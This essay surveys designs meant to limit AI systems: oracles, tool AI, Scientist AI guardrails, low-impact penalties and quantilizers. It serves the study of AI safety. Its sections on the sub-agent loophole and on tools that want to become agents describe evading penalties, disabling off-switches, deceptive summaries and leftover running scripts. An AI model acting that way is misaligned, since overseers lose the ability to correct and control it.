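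The Riemann proof passed all of Buzzard's tests, but hardly anyone understands it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. So for now, mathematicians have learned roughly what they would have learned from Alice's box, that the hypothesis is true. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results verified in Lean, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this basically an appeal to authority. Unlike the proof Alice would have destroyed, Alpöge's is public, so people can spend years extracting its ideas.

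People often want only one bit of information about a piece of software. A company that runs a program needs to know that no input can crash it, and seldom cares why. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers had already written tests that run these libraries on random inputs. The project turned the tests into exact mathematical statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the tested code fail. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

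This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can name anything very useful to do with a provability oracle. Bob's point about thinking up theorems is much weaker here, because the existing tests supplied the theorems. Secure software would also help with confinement, since an oracle's box and proof checker are programs that a hostile system might try to exploit.

Even so, none of this is evidence that a confined oracle would have done as well. Claude is a general model that Anthropic also sells for ordinary work, and it wrote fixes for the bugs it found as well as proofs. Torres notes that Alpöge spent months guiding it towards the Riemann proof. Nobody can guide a system that returns one bit and destroys its working. But most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so some theorems may need little guidance. A lab whose general model already proves theorems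 also has little commercial reason to build a separate, confined one.

The checker limits which proofs people accept, but it doesn't limit what the system does while looking for them. An agent could misuse its access to a computer while producing a flawless proof.

Checking a proof also establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. The library proofs cover 239 entry points in a simplified model of a computer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026) and leave out multithreading and faulty hardware, among other things (OpenNET). *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) finds that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part of verification. That is manageable for a file-reading library, but nobody knows how to write the theorem that a new AI system will be good for people, or that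 one policy on AI is wiser than another, and Alice wanted an oracle to answer those questions. Arbital's original challenge also stands, since a proof that one lab's software is secure doesn't stop another lab from building a dangerous agent.

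## Tool AI: systems that advise but do not act

A tool AI resembles an oracle in that people carry out whatever it recommends, but Karnofsky saw an important difference in that a tool would have no goals. The oracles researchers discussed in 2012 had goals, and their designers hoped to confine them or make the goals harmless. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he describes a tool as a program that calculates which action would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed set of data, and then displays that action with its likely intermediate results and other actions that would score well on P.

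Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic but gains nothing if a driver takes the top one. He concluded that a tool might misunderstand a question but would have no reason to deceive anyone. He also believed that programmers could build almost any AI this way, because most software already calculates an answer before acting on it, and they could leave out the part that acts.

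Some people had told Karnofsky that a very capable AI would have to rewrite its own code, which would make it an agent. He replied that programmers could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement to get a better tool. A tool might also need more data, and collecting data is an action, but it could report which data would help and why. People could then drop their checks on such requests one by one as experience showed that this was safe. Karnofsky accepted that somebody might build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, but he thought such a person would also ignore theories of safe agents, so the remedy was security.

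### What the user gets to see

In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn (GiveWell, 2011), Karnofsky sketched a tool as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best action. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that nobody knew how to write the parts that would determine what the user wants, predict what an action will do, find a good plan without trying every possible one, and explain that plan.

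A tool's safety depends heavily on the explanation it gives for its recommendations. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves that the protein will fold correctly, although a separate program such as AlphaFold could now help.

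Designers might require plans that users can understand. Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how this could go wrong. In the example, a patient asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells the patient that death is certain and near. The patient then dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Whether a tool would do this depends on what exactly it maximises. It could choose the action a with the highest value of

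E[P | people do a],

or the message m with the highest value of

E[P | people read m],

where E stands for the expected value. If the system scores actions on the assumption that people will carry them out, it gains nothing by frightening the patient. If it scores messages by what happens after people read them, a frightening falsehood can win. Commenters on Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) drew much the same distinction, and Karnofsky's tool belongs on the safer side of it.

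He clarified this in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, and a fixed procedure with no goal of its own would print the policy and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only have goals about its own sensory input, so nobody could ask it for a plan about the outside world, and that nobody could read its internal models. He also doubted that a superhuman planner could explain itself without considering how people would react to each statement.

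Language models have weakened the objection that people couldn't read a tool AI's plans, since these models describe plans in ordinary words. But developers train them using the approval of human raters, so an answer is rewarded for its effect on a reader. This is much closer to scoring messages by their results than to Karnofsky's fixed procedure for printing them.

Armstrong's main point applies even to a tool that never tries to persuade anyone. An efficient plan for ending human suffering would probably be a long list of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. People could judge it only from a summary. A large plan has far more consequences than anyone can read about, so the tool needs a standard for choosing which ones to include. If designers write down a standard that omits human autonomy, the tool may recommend a plan that destroys autonomy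 without mentioning the loss. If they define a good summary as one that people will later approve of, the summary of a plan that rewires people's minds to approve would qualify. They can't settle the standard by comparing sample summaries either, because they don't know what the plans behind the summaries would do. Designers therefore have to get the summary criteria right, just as they would have to get an agent's goal right.

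Armstrong concluded that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent, which seems too pessimistic. People can ask follow-up questions and stop a plan that starts to go wrong. He argued that a tool would favour plans nobody could or would want to stop, because a plan that people abandon halfway achieves little. This is true only if the tool takes people's reactions into account. A tool that scores each plan as though people will complete it has no such bias. Follow-up questions are a weaker protection, since they reveal only the harms that someone thinks to ask about.

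*Tools want to become agents* (2014) argues that, even with honest scoring, a tool AI's best advice may be to let it act. A good plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, and the AI is one of those resources.

### Why people might prefer agents

A tool could be perfectly safe and still fail because people preferred agents. This claim is separate from Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's and calls for different remedies. A law against agents, for example, would make tools more popular without making their summaries more honest. The fullest case that tools will lose to agents is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen's two main arguments are that agents will be worth more money and that they will be more intelligent.

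The economic part relies on Amdahl's law, which relates the speed of a process to the speed of its parts. If people take up a fraction h of the time and a machine the rest, then making the machine s times faster makes the whole process

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster, which can never be more than 1/h. Suppose a machine spends nine hours on a plan and a person spends one hour reviewing it. Dropping the review would save 10 per cent of the time. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours, and dropping the review would save 92 per cent. So the better a tool gets, the more its owner gains by turning it into an agent.

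The reviewer may also stop contributing much. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Human players now mostly prepare openings. Similarly, some drivers follow satellite navigation without thinking. Branwen expects users to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

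Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of AI because most software he knew worked that way. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the programs that need their approval and overlook the much larger number that don't. For example, a computer reallocates memory and a car changes its fuel mix without the user's approval.

Branwen's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can do anything a tool can, by giving an answer and taking no other action. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. To argue that agents are better, and not just equally good, Branwen goes through many ways in which choosing actions helps a system learn.

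One of them is choosing data. Suppose a system has to find, to within a thousandth, the dose on a scale from 0 to 1 at which a drug becomes harmful. It needs about a thousand tests if it picks doses at random, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In toy problems like this one, the number of tests needed for an error of ε falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). Some skills hardly appear in random data. A recording of random movements by a robot arm would probably contain no successful grips, so the system has to try movements and build on the promising ones. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached a professional's level by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

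However, most of these choices affect nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo, for example, played against itself in simulation. Branwen even counts attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input, as a kind of action, and ordinary chatbots depend on it. A tool in Karnofsky's sense can make all of these choices and still leave action in the outside world to people. The argument is much stronger when the information has to come from outside the computer, as in laboratory science, where requiring a person to approve every experiment slows down the learning as well as the work.

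### Drexler's specialists

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), Eric Drexler looks for a way to get very capable tools without giving any system broad knowledge of the world. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) Developers start with an AI that can already improve other AIs and have it produce the smallest system that still passes tests of general learning ability. Vocabulary, facts about biology and plans for the outside world take up space, and the system doesn't need them to pass the tests, so compression tends to remove them.

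The developers then teach copies of this nearly empty learner only what each copy needs for one job. A copy that designs hypersonic aircraft would learn about structures, heat and aerodynamics but nothing about language or politics. If the developers reset it after every task, it can't build a picture of the world from the questions people ask. The developers can still get broad abilities by linking specialized copies, with one translating between the others and the user.

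Drexler warned that safe parts might combine into a dangerous whole, and that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from everyday knowledge. His method also works only if AI learns to improve AI before it becomes a dangerous agent. Leading developers have since trained single models on a huge range of human writing, so today's models lack the separation between learning and knowledge that Drexler relied on.

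Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* makes a broader case, describing general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. On this view, a society could have superintelligent help with almost everything without building a single superintelligent agent. Branwen lists the report as a dissent from his own forecast, because Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. So far, labs have sold one general model for thousands of purposes rather than the narrow tools Drexler expected. But much of what customers buy is still a service in his sense, a limited task that ends when the model delivers the result.

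### Scientist AI

The most ambitious current proposal for a tool AI is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that to escape human control, an AI needs intelligence, goals, and ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

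It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The weight of a theory T, given data D, is proportional to

P(D | T) × 2^(−L),

where L is the number of bits it takes to state the theory. A theory gains weight by making the data probable and loses it by being long. To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. Suppose two theories are equally short and fit the data equally well, but one predicts that a drug will harm patients and the other that it won't. Scientist AI should then put the probability of harm at a half. A network trained in the usual way might settle on one theory and give a confident answer. There are far too many theories to list, so in practice a neural network has to approximate the average.

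Karnofsky's tool searches for the best action, whereas Scientist AI gives the probability of any statement people ask about, so it has no plan of its own to promote. It also treats text differently from a language model, which learns to continue what people write and can pick up their goals and deceptions. Scientist AI would record only that someone wrote X, and treat the truth of X as a separate question.

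Bengio and colleagues hope Scientist AI could speed up science and help people design more advanced AI safely. They also want to use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published a formal safety case. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training never reward the system for what happens after people use its predictions. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. They prove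 that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a billion were dangerous (R) and training could multiply that share by up to a thousand (C), the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and C to be small because nothing in training rewards such underestimates. They give no measured value for either number.

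They also reply to the objection that a system that aims at accuracy might learn to make the world easier to predict. Results from deployment, they say, never feed back into the same training run and can only enter a later one as ordinary observations. A prediction can also make itself true, as with the failing bank in the discussion of oracles. For these cases they propose a separate program, with rules that people can audit, to choose the safer of the consistent answers. A network might still develop a hidden goal, but they argue that to do serious harm it would have to give consistently wrong answers about risk, which training penalises. They admit that the network could hold beliefs that it can't put into words.

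The value of C is the most doubtful part of this case. Reasoning like an agent may be a good way to predict a world full of agents, in which case training could favour such reasoning without rewarding its consequences. Armstrong's problem also remains in a smaller form, because designers have to specify which harm the guardrail should prevent. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question and leave it open, though a mistake would affect only the guardrail, not what the predictor learns.

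LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as showing no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If that is right, the safety-capability dilemma does not apply to prediction. But the safety case doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Building such an agent would be easy, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. Someone could keep asking the predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answers and report back what happened. LawZero is now researching agentic extensions.

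The guardrail is a good answer to Branwen's economic argument, because a predictor that checks agents at machine speed doesn't have to replace them or make them wait for a person. But his argument about intelligence still applies. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. That will be hard to achieve if agents learn better than predictors do.

Much of Scientist AI also has yet to be built. The method for separating claims from facts is still a list of requirements, and as of 2025, researchers had tried the inference methods only on short theories in particular fields. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

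### Tools and agents in 2025 and 2026

The first chatbots built on large language models looked more like Karnofsky's tools than the agents Yudkowsky had in mind. They had acquired an unusually wide range of abilities mostly by predicting text, and they only answered prompts. This is good evidence that general ability doesn't require much agency.

Companies turned towards agents soon afterwards. By February 2025, Bengio and colleagues were describing leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that could plan and act across almost all human tasks. Requiring a person to approve every step would have severely hindered Claude when it formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026.

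Bengio most wants a system without goals for scientific research, which is changing in the same way. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system, unrelated to Scientist AI, that takes research from an idea to a finished paper without human help. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, discusses systems that propose hypotheses, test them in automated laboratories and use the results to decide what to try next. ARIA thinks this work is only beginning, but Branwen's argument about learning is strongest for such systems.

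Some evidence, such as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o1, also suggests that training by trial and error makes models more intelligent. But o1 can use what it learned to answer a question and leave any action to the person who asked, so better reasoning doesn't require letting a model act.

Branwen was therefore largely right about the direction of the market, but tools haven't disappeared. RAND models two extremes, a "Tool World" in which AI only assists people and an "Agent World" in which it works autonomously. The economy of 2026 contains some of each. Google still offers Maps because most people drive their own cars, while its sister company Waymo sells rides in self-driving cars. In medicine, most places still require a licensed person to prescribe, so a program that suggests a treatment usually has to leave the decision to a doctor. Branwen allowed for such cases, noting that regulation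 and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents.

Many people use chatbots only for advice, but the same model often works as an agent for other users. Whether it acts depends on the permissions each user gives it. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate advising from acting. But he expected a tool to be honest because it had never had goals, and a model trained as an agent may have acquired some. Taking away its permission to act doesn't remove those goals, and they could still affect its advice.

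## Low-impact agents: systems penalised for changing the world

A tool leaves action to people, whereas a low-impact agent acts for itself and pays a penalty for changing the world. In symbols, Armstrong and Levinstein have it maximise

U = u − μR,

where u is its success at the goal, R is its impact and μ is the weight. They want u to have a ceiling that the agent can nearly reach without much trouble, and R to have none. Otherwise a large enough gain in u could pay for any amount of damage. An agent rewarded for every paperclip it makes might always find another trillion worth the penalty, but one that needs only a hundred would not.

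Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a warehouse with a stack of glass in the way. It can do nothing, which gives u = 0 and R = 0. It can go round the glass, which is slow and gives u = 0.8 and R = 1. Or it can go straight through, which gives u = 1 and R = 5. The robot picks the plan with the highest U:

| μ | Do nothing | Go round | Go through | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.95 | Go through |
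| 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | Go round |
| 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −4.00 | Do nothing |

The robot stops breaking the glass once μ passes 0.05 and stops working altogether once μ passes 0.8. A designer who started with a high μ and kept halving it would always reach a value at which the robot works without breaking the glass, because 0.8 is sixteen times 0.05.

That range exists only because R gives going round a much smaller impact than going through. Suppose R also counts 20 units of harmless change on either route, such as the robot's motors warming the air. Going round now has an impact of 21 and going through 25. The robot breaks the glass if μ is below 0.04 and does nothing if μ is above 0.04, so no weight makes it go round. Whether the safety-capability dilemma holds for low-impact agents therefore depends largely on how well designers can define R.

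### A world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact against a world in which the AI never switched on. To make that world a real possibility, they would send the starting signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI must then act so that the future it expects if the signal gets through stays close to the one it would expect if the signal were blocked. They would also seal the AI in a box, mainly so that the sight of it running doesn't itself change what people do.

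Physically, everything the AI does changes the future, if only by moving atoms. One of their definitions of R, which they call "twenty billion questions", ignores most of that. Designers choose an enormous number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices in Shanghai. If V is one complete set of answers, then

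R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|.

If the measure used a single yes-or-no question, an AI that raised the chance of a yes from 50 to 53 per cent would have an impact of 0.03. The measure uses many questions, and they need not matter to anyone, so some can be about Jupiter's moon Io. The hope is that an AI could not take over the world without changing some of the answers, and that there would be too many questions for it to get around them all.

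R compares probabilities, so most accidental effects barely increase it. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Eating apricots instead of biscuits leads the voter to switch candidates, which decides the election. The AI could not have predicted this, so its estimates of the outcome are nearly the same with or without the breakfast, and R stays small.

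### Letting a chosen effect through

A penalty on all large changes also rules out good ones. Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest remedy is to exempt the AI's message from the penalty by comparing a world where the AI is on to one where it is off, with the same message sent in both. This leaves the message as the AI's only route to influence, but the message can be as dangerous as an oracle's answer.

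Designers can restrict the message further by comparing only worlds in which it turned out well. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and a program picks one at random if the AI is off. Later, people announce whether the chosen share beat all the others. The AI has to keep the world where its tip succeeds similar to the world where a random tip succeeds, which would happen one time in a thousand. It can make a successful tip likely, but it is penalised if it makes the rest of the world very different.

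Their most ingenious scheme uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each counts its impact only in worlds where the other is off. The laser would miss in those worlds anyway, so giving the right coordinate changes very little. But both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits. Saving the Earth from an asteroid is a powerful act, so a low-impact system need not fail Yudkowsky's pivotal-act test. However, the scheme breaks down if the AIs can detect each other. All three methods also achieve their useful effect through a message that people or machines act on, so an agent limited in this way is close to being an oracle.

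### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner's proposal, attainable utility preservation, drops the list of facts and asks how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder. Designers give the agent n auxiliary goals, which may be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

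task reward − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Designers don't have to write down the correct goal. If actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many, protecting a few random goals should protect the correct one too. Turner and colleagues needed only five random goals in the first experiments, which used small grid worlds.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost anything, and its designers can no longer correct it. The penalty is also why the agent in the crate experiment never went to its goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to achieve anything else. Turner and colleagues had scaled the penalty for this total loss to exactly λ, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ.

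Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing now, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein compare with the agent never having started. Turner and colleagues changed the baseline because of cases like a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty grows with the difference from a world without the robot, the robot has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed.

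But looking only one step ahead misses slow effects. In one test, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled a switch within two steps. Disabling it at the first step brought a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second. A comparison with actual shutdown would have made the penalty 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor used in the test. The simplest version of the agent failed this test. Turner and colleagues suggest predicting the results of both choices several steps ahead, which makes the penalty for disabling the switch much larger.

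### The SafeLife experiments

Those grids had a few dozen states each, whereas *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a game with billions of states. The game builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid creating and destroying cells, and it can disrupt a fragile pattern just by walking past.

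In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli rewarded agents for building grey patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

They used a single auxiliary goal and did not design it by hand. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect from any position. In the standard set-up, the agent then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The results below compare it with an agent that had no penalty.

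| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues found a negative alignment tax on two of four tasks, meaning that the penalised agent performed better than the ordinary one. They accept that avoiding side effects may reduce the performance of an agent that plays perfectly, but their agents were still learning, and they think the penalty may have guided the learning. In a separate comparison of settings on the first task, the penalised agent earned 98 per cent of the ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects.

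A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting grid, sometimes prevented more damage on grids where little moved by itself. But when yellow cells appeared at random, the agent under this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

The warehouse pattern also appeared here. When the experimenters let λ rise to 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving entirely. They found a useful setting by tuning on one task, then used it on all four. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, since more goals had helped in the small grids. Most of the tests used the same eight levels on which the agent had trained, though some versions still reduced side effects without losing reward when every level was new.

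### Penalties on language-model agents

Nobody can compute Qᵢ for an agent that writes software or sends emails. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces it with scores from overseers, which may be smaller language models or simple rules. The main model proposes several actions, always including a cautious default such as deferring to a person. Each overseer scores every action, and an action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from the default's.

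After each step the weight changes by

η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm people will tolerate and η sets the speed of adjustment. If α is 5 per cent, a harmful action (ℓ = 1) raises the weight by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes nineteen harmless actions to cancel one harmful one.

On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with deliberately harmful aims. On MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games, the method substantially reduced unethical choices without reducing reward. In both tests, the rate of harm stayed close to the chosen target. These are among the best results for any bounded design, because they show a fairly weak supervisor limiting a stronger system while it does useful work.

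The safety guarantee rests on a proof that the agent always chooses the default action once the penalty's weight is high enough, so it holds only if the default is harmless. *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a self-driving car entering a bend, where the default of doing nothing means crashing.

Other recent work avoids weighing impact against the task. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks several safety goals, including a form of attainable utility preservation, above the task, so better task performance can't justify a larger impact. Most practical methods don't use a penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard called POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse, and another called Progent, which gives each action only the permissions it needs.

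### Shah's three requirements

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that an impact measure can be objective, meaning free of human values, while also being safe enough to prevent every catastrophe and useful enough to let the AI do something worthwhile. The first two are easy to achieve if the measure doesn't have to be useful. Shah gives the example of an agent whose goal is worth at most 1 and which receives a penalty of 1.01 for any action other than doing nothing. The penalty requires no knowledge of human values, but it always outweighs the goal, so the agent does nothing, like Yudkowsky's rock.

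Victoria Krakovna, who studies side effects at Google DeepMind, identifies three problems with an objective measure of impact. The first is that most physical changes don't matter to anyone. Heat and the movement of air molecules could outweigh everything else in R, as the warm air did in the warehouse. *Low-impact agency* retells a worse case of Armstrong's, in which an AI notices that its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, this would be a far larger change than killing everyone.

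Krakovna's second reason is the butterfly effect. Someone who takes a different route to work may change which people are born. People deal with this by holding one another responsible only for consequences they could have predicted, but an agent under the same rule might cause unpredictable ones on purpose. Designers could prevent this by making the agent worse at prediction, but that would also make it less useful. Finally, the world is chaotic, so even waiting is irreversible, and a measure of whether the agent could restore an earlier state will always show that it could not. If researchers can't solve these problems, she expects a strong trade-off between safety and capability, because a penalty heavy enough to stop the dangerous actions will also stop the harmless ones.

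In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna largely agreed with Shah that a useful measure can't be free of human values. If a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, this is harmless unless someone needed that particular water, and an objective measure can't account for that. She doesn't think this rules out impact measures, because a measure can use human values as long as it is easier to get right than a full account of them.

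People disagree less about what counts as a large change than about what is good. *Low-impact agency* points out that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a major act. Designers can also be cautious by counting an action as high-impact if anyone would. They may get some of the information without asking people. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it, and Shah helped to develop a method that learns from such clues. Chaos is less of a problem for a measure based on options, since an agent can preserve the ability to have a vase in the room even if it can never restore the same arrangement of atoms.

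Some critics argue that if we have to teach an AI about human values, we might as well teach it all of them and drop the penalty. Krakovna is unsure, but she thinks a separate penalty would at least be easier to inspect. The stronger reply is that an agent with a penalty needs only partial knowledge of human values to find a careful route around the glass, whereas an agent without one needs to know the value of everything it might break.

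A low-impact agent may be able to do very little if an action counts as high-impact whenever anyone would object to it. Shah suspected that attainable utility preservation, as it then stood, would not let an AI safely design a robot to care for elderly people, partly because the design might help someone build a dangerous AI. Turner answered that nobody had yet spent much time making the method less restrictive, and that earlier problems with impact measures had also looked impossible to solve.

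Shah admits that the claim about the three requirements is unproved, and the experiments do not settle it. Almost everything in SafeLife is something a player might care about, so the game hardly tests whether a measure can ignore irrelevant changes, such as the movement of air molecules. The overseers of language-model agents avoid the problem by giving up objectivity, since their scores already reflect what people care about. Shah's argument threatens only a formula that needs no human judgement, and low-impact agents do not require such a formula.

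### The sub-agent loophole

A clever enough agent may still get round a good measure of impact. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could build a more powerful sub-agent to pursue its goal while keeping the first agent's abilities at the level they would have had anyway. If the first agent could score 10 on an auxiliary goal whether it had waited or acted, its penalty is zero, whatever the sub-agent is doing to the rest of the world.

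*Low-impact agency* gives the general rule that a sub-agent can defeat a penalty that stops an agent from gaining ability, but not one that stops it from losing ability. The sub-agent could also be a person whom the agent persuades to do the work.

If the agent compares each action with doing nothing now, the sub-agent will be running in both cases, so its effects aren't penalised. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing the world with one that never had the AI, and the answers to the twenty billion questions would reflect a change in Shanghai's share prices whoever caused it. But this comparison again gives the robot a reason to return the vase to the conveyor belt, so designers can close one loophole only by reopening the other.

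Turner tried to repair the method by penalising any increase in the agent's ability to pursue its own goal. To hide new power, an agent would then have to give up the ability it wanted that power for. Armstrong found that the agent could still avoid the penalty by programming its sub-agent so that, at every stage of construction, continuing and pausing for a turn have the same expected result, which leaves no difference to penalise. Critics added that the repaired version no longer discourages the agent from breaking vases, because breaking one may not affect the agent's own goal.

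Turner still hoped that a better design would solve the problem, but gave a 25 per cent chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. For systems less capable than people, Turner gave a 65 per cent chance that some version of the method would prevent side effects across a very wide range of real tasks. On these estimates, Turner came close to accepting the dilemma for superhuman agents but rejected it for weaker ones.

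To exploit the loophole, an agent must build something stronger than itself without incurring the penalty during construction. No agent in SafeLife could do this, but language-model agents can already do a modest version of it, such as writing a script that keeps running after the agent has stopped. Overseers who score each action have an advantage over a formula that measures only the agent's own abilities, because they can object to the script before it runs. But they have to understand what the script does, which becomes harder as the agent's abilities exceed theirs.

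## Quantilizers: systems that choose at random among good options

Designers of a quantilizer need a base distribution they can trust instead of the measure of impact that a low-impact agent requires. The abstract of Jessica Taylor's 2016 workshop paper on quantilizers, which MIRI published, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

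Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and only the plan with the highest estimated profit would crash the market. The trader crashes the market one time in 1,000. A maximiser, which always picks the top plan, crashes it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest estimated profit, so it crashes the market one time in 100.

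### The guarantee

At q = 0.1, a tenfold increase is the worst that can happen. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. Once the quantilizer has discarded everything below the top fraction q, the remaining probabilities add up to q, so it divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1. (If an action straddles the boundary, only the part above it counts.) The quantilizer's probability of choosing any action therefore satisfies

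Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. The designers don't have to know what the harm is or which actions cause it, as long as actions drawn from the base distribution seldom do. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any individual action in it.

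Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same limit. Suppose a rule gives some action a probability above D(a)/q. If that action is the only harmful one, the rule's expected harm is more than 1/q times the base distribution's. So a rule that respects the limit for every possible kind of harm must keep every action's probability at or below D(a)/q. Within that constraint, a rule maximizes expected score by giving the highest-scoring action its full D(a)/q, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

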